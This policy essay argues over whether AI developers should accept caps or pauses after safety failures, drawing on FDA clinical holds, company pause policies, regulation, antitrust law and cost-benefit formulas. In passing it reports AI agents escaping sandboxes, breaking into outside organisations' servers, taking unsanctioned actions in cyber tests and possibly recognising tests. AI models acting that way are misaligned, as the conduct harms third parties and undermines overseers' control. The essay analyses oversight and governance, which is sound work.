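Before putting a clinical trial on hold, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It can impose the hold by telephone but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. To have the hold lifted, the sponsor must send a *complete response* that addresses every problem the FDA listed. The FDA then has 30 calendar days to answer in writing, and must give reasons for lifting or keeping the hold. A sponsor that disagrees with the reasons can ask the agency to reconsider.

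If the FDA misses its deadline, the hold stays in force. A sponsor that hears nothing for 30 days after its first application may start the trial, but once the FDA has found a serious problem, a sponsor that hears nothing after its complete response must keep waiting.

### A gene therapy held below its highest dose

In October 2019 the FDA imposed a partial hold on a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. AveXis, owned by Novartis, was testing a version that doctors inject into the fluid around the spinal cord. Its trial in young children used three doses.

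In a small animal study, AveXis found inflammation in the dorsal root ganglia, clusters of sensory nerve cells beside the spinal cord, and some of the nerve cells had degenerated or died. Novartis said it had found no corresponding sensory problems in patients. The FDA stopped recruitment for the highest dose because of the animal findings. AveXis had already finished recruiting for the two lower doses.

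The hold lasted 21 months. Novartis ran another toxicology study in monkeys, and in August 2021 the FDA accepted that the results answered its questions, without any change to the drug. Novartis then ran its final large trial at the middle dose, and the FDA approved the treatment in November 2025 under the name Itvisma, so patients never needed the dose the FDA had barred.

The delay still mattered, because people with this disease lose nerve cells that do not grow back. The FDA's 30-day deadline could do little to shorten it, since the deadline limits only how long the agency takes to read the evidence, and producing that evidence took most of the 21 months.

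Novartis did the monkey study because it knew the drug best and had the strongest reason to work quickly, and the FDA judged the results. An AI regulator could divide the work with a developer in the same way. The regulator would need enough experts to judge the developer's evidence, but it wouldn't need to know how to retrain a model.

### What the judge stands to lose

A simple calculation shows why it matters who makes the decision. Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile when

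chance that the fix has failed × harm if it has > cost of waiting

Suppose another month of testing would cost an AI developer $100 million, and a failed fix would cause $10 billion of harm. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 1%. But if the developer would pay for only a tenth of the harm, waiting is worthwhile for the developer only if that chance is above 10%. At a 5% chance of failure, it would profit from restarting even though society as a whole would be better off if it waited.

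Competition widens the gap between the developer's interests and the public's. When a customer switches to a rival during the delay, the developer loses business, but the rival may serve that customer just as well, in which case the public loses little. Legal liability narrows the gap by making the developer pay for more of the harm its system causes.

A regulator can err in the opposite direction by being too cautious. Officials can expect hearings and bad press if they release a dangerous product too early, but few people notice if a useful one arrives a year late. The FDA's duty to give reasons and reply within 30 days partly remedies this, because officials can't avoid blame by never answering.

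CERN didn't need an outside judge to make it keep its collider at half energy, because a second accident would mostly have harmed CERN itself. But when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, the people harmed had no part in deciding when the tests would resume.

### Promises to pause

AI developers have tried to commit in advance to limits on their own work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out safety levels for increasingly dangerous models. Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe.

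The second version, in October 2024, added a broader exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that its models would add little to the total risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, removed the promise to pause.

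The early policy imposed some discipline, since Anthropic had to make its changes in public and critics could compare the versions. But the company could still change the policy if it later judged differently, whereas a sponsor under a clinical hold cannot change section 312.42, the regulation that governs the hold.

In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this a pledge the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

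OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards before release for models with "High" capability. For the next level, "Critical", it also requires them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet the Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

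The promise sets a strict rule for stopping, but OpenAI writes the standard for restarting and decides whether it has met that standard. In August 2026, when Astra might have reached the Critical level, OpenAI paused only the internal work that did not meet its new security rules. That is consistent with the framework if those rules amounted to the missing Critical standard, which was also for OpenAI to judge.

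### Anthropic's halts and its six-week delay

Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude had hacked three unnamed organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That summer Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity evaluations, and it paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The company itself chose these limits in response to a failure.

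Its better-known delay, the six-week postponement of pretraining announced on 30 November, did not follow a failure. In September, Dario Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

Anthropic wanted the time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. It had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

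The 18,000 repairs are evidence of effort and of how many weaknesses there were, but only weak evidence of how many remain. A more informative measure would be how many new weaknesses a fresh team could find in a fixed time, and whether that number was falling.

More promisingly, Mathur reports that Anthropic now assesses whether a significant algorithmic advance is safe, and whether people can still monitor the resulting model, before using the advance in training. This check comes before a long training run can spread unwanted behaviour, which may then be harder to correct.

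Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. Tech Trenches describes this as a hold on some newer models until the classifiers that detect misuse improve. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, so customers could keep using very recent models.

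Outsiders would have trouble confirming the delay to pretraining, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day the run begins. A stock market filing of 26 October offers a partial check. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already told investors in that filing that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model for more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blog's writer believes that Anthropic did postpone something. That risk gives Anthropic a reason to report the delay honestly, but securities law doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding whether six weeks was enough.

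### How much the waiting periods slow things down

Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors, and Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day version. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents this and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect of these measures using the group's computer model. His results appear in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026):

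| Measure | Median delay in AI fully automating AI research | Median delay in AI automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, for every improvement to a model | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay to pretraining has a much smaller effect. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (5% to 7% of the delay), though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

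All these estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland's group favours a much longer slowdown. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a six-week delay could erase a good part of Anthropic's lead over a rival but barely change when dangerous systems arrive.

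The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days.

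Besides slowing progress, a wait can give people time to test a model before it influences its successors. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and 14 days would be more than four times as long. To get that benefit, Anthropic would have to give outside testers the model at the start of the period and be willing to extend the wait if they found a problem. Under the rule as announced, the wait ends after 14 days whatever the testers find.

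### A safety case needs a reader who can refuse it

Developers could put their evidence for a fix into a safety case. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for AI. It wrote that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages and should ideally give an upper limit for the probability of a catastrophe from training or deploying the model.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in the safety of other technologies, call for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. They define a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Someone has to challenge such an argument to find out whether it is defensible, and many developers have no reviewer with both the expertise to do so and the power to reject it.

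When the FDA restricts a drug trial, it writes the questions that the sponsor's complete response must address, so the sponsor can't answer only the easy ones. The trial stays restricted if the FDA finds the answers poor. If an AI developer writes both the questions and the answers, and its own leaders approve them while a costly training run waits, its response can become a justification for a decision they have already made.

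Risk reports, in which developers assess the dangers of their models, raise the same problem, thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He supports requiring outside audits of these reports, but asks who the auditors would be and who would decide what a report must contain. He values the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have published voluntarily, which often contain embarrassing or alarming findings, but he doubts that anyone could write a legal requirement that an unwilling company couldn't easily satisfy on paper.

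His evidence is that Anthropic has written one framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate scaling policy for its real decisions. OpenAI also has two frameworks. It published its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU, while its Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Having two documents is not necessarily evasive, since a company may want to do more than the law demands, but outsiders can usually enforce only the legal one.

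### What governments can already order

The European Union has the clearest power to restrict a general-purpose AI model. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer ignores such a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

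The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It may hold a structured dialogue with the developer first. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. Unlike the FDA, which has 30 days, the Commission has no deadline under the article for answering a developer that says it has finished the repair.

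These powers mainly cover models on the market, but the July breach began in an internal test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight, as happened in the July breach. A regulator that can withdraw a product could still have difficulty stopping the test or training run that caused the harm.

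California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but the developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also small for large developers. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, about 81,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation.

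Anthropic has also supported New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups both with California's law as transparency measures. The public can learn through such measures that a developer has restarted a dangerous run, but officials need a different power to prevent the restart.

At the federal level, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have signed an accord with the White House, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then.

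The companies must hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors would check. They also choose the auditors, who may hesitate to upset a client. The internal controls relate more closely to the July breach, since the companies agreed to monitor whether models access digital systems in unexpected ways. The published milestones don't give the auditors or the government power to keep a run stopped.

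### The law that Amodei proposes

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw a model that poses unacceptable risk. The proposal would cover companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder.

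Six months is too long an interval for judging a restart, because OpenAI's largest run had been running again for only 23 days when another of the company's models escaped. In his November essay, Amodei went further and proposed that companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and that the government be able to block that work as well as a commercial release.

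A law like this could still fail to cover the decision that mattered at OpenAI. A company that resumes a paused run isn't clearly starting to train a new model, so it may not need a new assessment. Lawmakers could cover such restarts by requiring an assessment before any that follow a serious incident, much as the FDA requires a complete response before a suspended trial may continue.

Amodei wants officials to follow a well-defined administrative process when they decide whether to block a model, so that their decisions aren't arbitrary or secret. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable, because the science of risk assessment is too weak. He would still prefer a government's judgement to that of a company weighing the risks and benefits of its own work.

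The clinical hold shows that a process can be well defined even when the judgement isn't. Section 312.42 gives no number for an "unreasonable" risk, but it states who decides, on what grounds, how quickly the agency must explain the hold, and what happens while the two sides disagree. An AI law could specify all of this now, and officials could add numerical thresholds as the tests improve.

An AI regulator's procedure would probably need to be faster than the FDA's, because a developer may train several versions of a model in the 21 months that Novartis waited. The regulator could reply within days to a narrow request, such as permission to resume training without internet access, and take longer over a request to restore that access. The narrow request would need less evidence, but someone would still have to check that the limit addressed the danger. The dispute over running San Onofre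 at 70% power was about this question.

An agency needs to see a company's work to judge it, so Amodei also wants evaluators with roughly an employee's access to work inside every frontier company. He compares this to bank supervision, according to Diario TI. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. According to WPXI, METR's researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

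thezvi writes that in practice the companies are not giving evaluators everything that employee-like access implies, partly to protect trade secrets. Bank supervisors also see trade secrets, and the law requires them to keep those secrets confidential. Even an evaluator with complete access can only advise, unless a regulator can act on the advice.

Amodei would also still let states pass stricter laws than the federal one, and let people sue a company for carelessness even if it had complied with the rules. Liability makes a developer expect to pay for more of the harm it causes, but only if courts can trace the harm to the developer and the developer has enough money to pay. thezvi quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

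### A standards body run by the developers

Anthropic is nevertheless helping to build a form of self-regulation. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is reportedly called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but people familiar with the plan told The Information that they were going ahead without it (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

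Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. FINRA can fine brokers, suspend them or bar them from the industry. These penalties are effective because the law generally requires firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

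A body without government backing would lack compulsory membership and government supervision. A developer could leave if the body refused to approve its fix, and companies that never joined could ignore its decisions. Members would also be judging their rivals. They might be too strict because a competitor's delay helps them, or too lenient because they expect to need approval themselves one day. Independent staff with a guaranteed budget would reduce both biases.

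In November, OpenAI's leaders complained that they had to pause without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. The body could still help with this by defining which tests a model must pass after escaping from a sandbox, having the same outside team run them at each company, and publishing the results. A developer that restarted after failing those tests would at least have to explain itself to its customers and insurers.

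## Should AI developers accept such caps? The arguments

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

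A cap after a failure is a narrower proposal, because it applies only to the developer whose system failed. The case for it has four premises, all of them disputed: an early failure suggests that more will follow, greater scale raises the expected harm, developers can find the cause and test the fix below the cap, and the harm avoided outweighs the losses from the delay.

### An early failure suggests more to come

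After one failure, an observer should usually expect a higher failure rate than before. In Littlewood and Wright's model, the first failure doubles the expected rate. Amodei extends this reasoning to other companies. He thinks every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it, because similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry. The UK's AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

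But some failures have a local cause and are weak evidence of how a model will behave in future. Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems after the company accidentally gave them internet access during tests. Engineers can remove a connection like that in minutes. In August Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI announced a pause four days later.

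A local cause is a good reason to lift a cap quickly, but developers rarely know at the start that the cause is local. OpenAI treated the early July problem as a fault in one shared service, and its agents were back online about a day after testing resumed. The accidental connection at Anthropic explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked real organisations once there.

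### Greater scale raises the expected harm

Amodei argues that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one in July, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his judgement rather than a measured estimate.

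Behaviour may improve as ability grows, though. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told a forum in Seoul that as models become more capable, "they become in a lot of ways more controllable too" (Bernama, 2024). A more capable model may understand its instructions more accurately, and it has less need to cheat on tasks it can solve honestly. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor on several tests but worse on others.

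Greater ability is safe on balance only if behaviour improves faster than the potential damage grows. If a new model misbehaves half as often but can do three times as much damage each time, the expected harm rises by 50%. People also tend to give a well-behaved model more access and less supervision. Two years after Kwon's remark, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

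Kwon's point counts against caps on capability. If the newer model is safer, such a cap would keep people using the less safe one. Limiting what either model can access avoids that problem.

### Developers can find the cause and test the fix below the cap

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, objected to this premise in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that alignment research depends on feedback, because researchers improve their methods by trying them on advanced models and seeing what goes wrong. In her view, a pause would leave them without new models to learn from. Her objection is strongest for faults that appear only at larger scale, since researchers can't find them by studying a small model.

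Amodei partly agrees. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He now thinks researchers can learn an almost endless amount from current models about how AI goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. So he and Belrose disagree mainly about whether current models already have the faults that will matter later, and the July breach showed that they have some of them.

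A cap after a failure also gives researchers more to study than a general moratorium would, because the model that failed still exists. They can run it at full strength in an isolated system while the cap keeps it away from everyone else.

That still leaves faults that first appear in larger models, which the developer can find only by scaling up. Suppose a fault first appears somewhere between the present size and ten times that size. If the developer scales up tenfold in one step, the resulting model could be almost ten times the size at which the fault begins. If the developer at most doubles the size each time and checks the model before continuing, the model will be no more than twice that size when the fault is found, though reaching the tenfold size would take four steps instead of one. This assumes that the checks detect the fault, which is doubtful for models that recognise tests.

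### When the harm avoided exceeds the cost

Let h be the weekly chance of a serious failure without a cap, r the share of that risk that remains under the cap, L the loss from a failure, and c the weekly cost of the cap. Capping pays when

(1 − r) × h × L > c

Suppose a failure would cost $10 billion, the cap removes 80% of the risk (so r is 0.2), and each week of delay costs the developer and its customers $50 million. In the last column, the developer would pay only a tenth of the $10 billion, and outsiders would bear the rest.

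| Weekly chance of failure, h | Harm avoided per week | Part of it the developer would have paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $8 million | $0.8 million |
| 0.5% | $40 million | $4 million |
| 1% | $80 million | $8 million |
| 2% | $160 million | $16 million |
| 10% | $800 million | $80 million |

The cap is worthwhile for society when h is above 0.625%, but a developer that bears the whole $50 million comes out ahead only when h is above 6.25%.

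The size of the loss, L, matters as much as its probability. If Amodei is right that it could be hundreds of billions of dollars, say $300 billion, the cap is worth its cost once the weekly chance exceeds about 0.02%, or 1% a year. People who consider such a disaster fantasy will put L far lower and often reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

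Developers weighing a cap should count the benefits that other people lose through delay. Amodei, who expects AI to help cure most major diseases, writes that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. If a cap delays a cure, some patients will die waiting. But a narrow cap may delay cures very little. If Lifland is right that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days, the postponement may delay useful ones about as little.

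The formula compares a single cap with doing nothing, whereas a developer can usually choose between several. The best choice is the one with the largest harm avoided minus cost. These invented figures use the same loss of $10 billion:

| Limit | Share of risk left | Weekly cost | Net weekly benefit if h is 1% | Net weekly benefit if h is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No internet access | 40% | $10 million | $50 million | $590 million |
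| No internet access and smaller training runs | 20% | $50 million | $30 million | $750 million |
| Full stop | 0% | $150 million | −$50 million | $850 million |

At moderate risk, the narrow, less disruptive limit is best even though it leaves the most danger, while a high enough risk justifies stopping completely. A developer that has just had an unexplained failure may not know how high the risk is. It can stop completely at first, then move to a narrower limit as it learns the cause.

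A cap is less disruptive when developers and their customers have prepared for it. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, proposed that developers plan a range of responses to dangers they discover after release, from restricting particular users or uses to withdrawing the model. Developers would agree these steps with customers in advance, much as an electricity company might tell a factory that it may have to cut the supply. The steps would not affect copies of a model whose weights are public.

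The same formula gives the condition for lifting the cap. In the first example, the developer would need to show that the weekly chance of failure had fallen below 0.625%. By the rule of three, showing this from a clean record alone would take 480 weeks of full operation, or more than nine years, so most of the evidence would have to come from direct tests of the fix and from barriers that hold even if the model misbehaves.

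### Rivals who keep going

AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might be safer if they slowed together, but any that slows alone risks falling behind. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June 2026 statement in which Anthropic wrote that pausing alone would change which developer led without creating the wider deliberation Anthropic wanted. Felstead also notes that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months, and no lab did.

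The same argument applies between countries. Chris Meserole, who runs the industry group Frontier Model Forum, testified that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months but now lead by 4 to 6, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A two-week halt to all progress would use up roughly a tenth of that lead, and a six-month halt would use up all of it.

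If some of the risk simply moves to a less careful rival, the decision rule needs another term. Let s be the share of the avoided risk that reappears elsewhere:

(1 − s) × (1 − r) × h × L > c

If s is one half, the weekly chance needed to justify the cap in the first example doubles to 1.25%. For a long, general slowdown, s could be high. For a short cap on a specific fault it should be low, because customers who switch to another company will no longer be using OpenAI's leaky sandbox.

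Withholding a model can even protect a lead. Chinese labs have trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, which Meserole blames for part of the narrowing gap between them. Just Security points out that releasing a model only to trusted partners at first could delay distillation, provided that other American companies with comparable models did the same.

Many opponents think a cap would cost the economy too much, however long it lasted. Axios reported in July that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Trump rejected the September calls for a slowdown, and Chinese state media called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The investor David Sacks complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI". Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks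 says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

Others reject temporary caps as too weak. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter, told Axios that a "unilateral temporary pause" would not keep people in charge of their civilisation. He wants governments to stop anyone from creating superhuman autonomous systems. If he is right that nobody can make such systems safe, a cap with a release criterion only postpones the harm. Developers who accept caps should therefore be willing to leave one in place if the fix is never verified.

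### What builds up during a pause

Belrose also warned that a pause could end in a sudden jump in capability. While training is on hold, companies keep buying chips and researchers keep finding better methods, so the first model trained after the pause could be far ahead of the last one trained before it. People would have no intermediate models to learn from.

The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose a developer's computing power doubles each year and its methods become three times as efficient. Its effective compute would then grow sixfold a year, which works out to 7% during a two-week pause, 23% during a six-week one, and 36-fold in two years. The objection is serious for a moratorium lasting years but minor for pauses like OpenAI's.

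After a long pause, a developer doesn't have to use everything it has accumulated at once. It can limit the size of the first run afterwards and build the models it would otherwise have skipped. Competition makes this hard because every company has a reason to jump straight to the largest model it can afford, so a rule for ending a long pause would also have to cover the restart.

Capping only public release creates a similar gap. Elon Musk expected research to continue but thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The models would keep improving inside the company, which is where OpenAI's July breach began. When the developer released one, everyone else would have to adjust to several generations of progress at once.

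### Caps and the incentive to hide failures

A developer that expects a cap after every reported failure has a reason to report fewer. If it thinks only of money, it will report when

cost of the cap < chance that others find out × penalty for hiding it

A developer that loses $50 million a week under a cap loses $100 million in two weeks. If an unreported failure has a 20% chance of coming out, the penalty for hiding it has to exceed $500 million to make hiding more expensive, on average, than reporting. California's law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, though a company caught hiding a failure could also face lawsuits and lose customers. Cruise lost its permits after regulators concluded that it had withheld part of a crash video.

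Failures that harm outsiders often become public anyway, as Hugging Face's announcement showed. Developers have more incentive to hide near misses, such as an agent finding a way out of its sandbox but not using it. If near misses have a 2% chance of becoming public, the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed $5 billion to deter developers. Yet near misses are among the most useful warnings, because engineers can learn from them before anyone is hurt. OpenAI's early sightings of the message board were warnings of this kind, and staff may be slower to report them if they expect a report to stop their colleagues' work.

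Lawmakers can make it harder for companies to hide safety incidents. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would report incidents themselves. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require developers of the most capable models to report safety incidents and submit to outside verification, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Regulators could also reduce the penalty for honesty by giving companies that report promptly a shorter or narrower cap, and by not imposing one automatically after a near miss.

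Investigations can encourage or discourage openness about incidents. *Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central, reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is examining how AI companies disclose and contain incidents, and that it also plans to compel testimony from the AI evaluator METR. Punishing concealment would encourage reports, but companies and their evaluators may write less down if what they disclose becomes the main evidence against them.

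### Agreements between competitors

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a way to address competition between developers. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met defined safety thresholds.

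In the United States such a scheme could be illegal. The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts normally condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. Felstead explains that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. The risk is small if each company decides for itself, greater if they sign separate contracts with a shared auditor, and greatest if they formally agree to pause. Notifying one another, verifying compliance and punishing defectors would make a pause more effective, but they are also evidence of an agreement.

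Safety may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Private plaintiffs can sue even if federal officials approve of the pause, and a company that loses could owe three times the damages.

However, none of this stops a developer from capping its own work after its own failure, as OpenAI did. The legal difficulty arises when one company's failure obliges its competitors to stop too. Companies can probably also warn each other about specific vulnerabilities. US agencies said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that as a useful model, although it may not cover the pace of development or release timing.

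Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The term "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, who suspects the companies of using safety rules to keep competitors out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same accusation, arguing that only rich, established companies could afford the new obligations. A cap triggered by a company's own failure is less open to this criticism, since it burdens whichever company failed. But small companies could still struggle if lifting the cap required evidence that only a large safety team could produce.

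In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that the commercial race is harmful, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it and asks whether the industry should police itself. His objection is a reason to have someone outside the industry set the limits.

A bill from July offers a narrower exemption. It would protect companies that coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI to address listed security risks. They would have to notify the Justice Department first and be able to prove that they acted in good faith and for that purpose alone. A Just Security article describes the bill favourably, but it was written by people whose organisation advised the sponsors. Most competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. Guidance would be quicker,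 but it would not bind private plaintiffs.

A legal duty to stop would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. That standard might not have covered the July breach, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so a rule for restarts would need a lower threshold. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is still unclear what they will do about AI.
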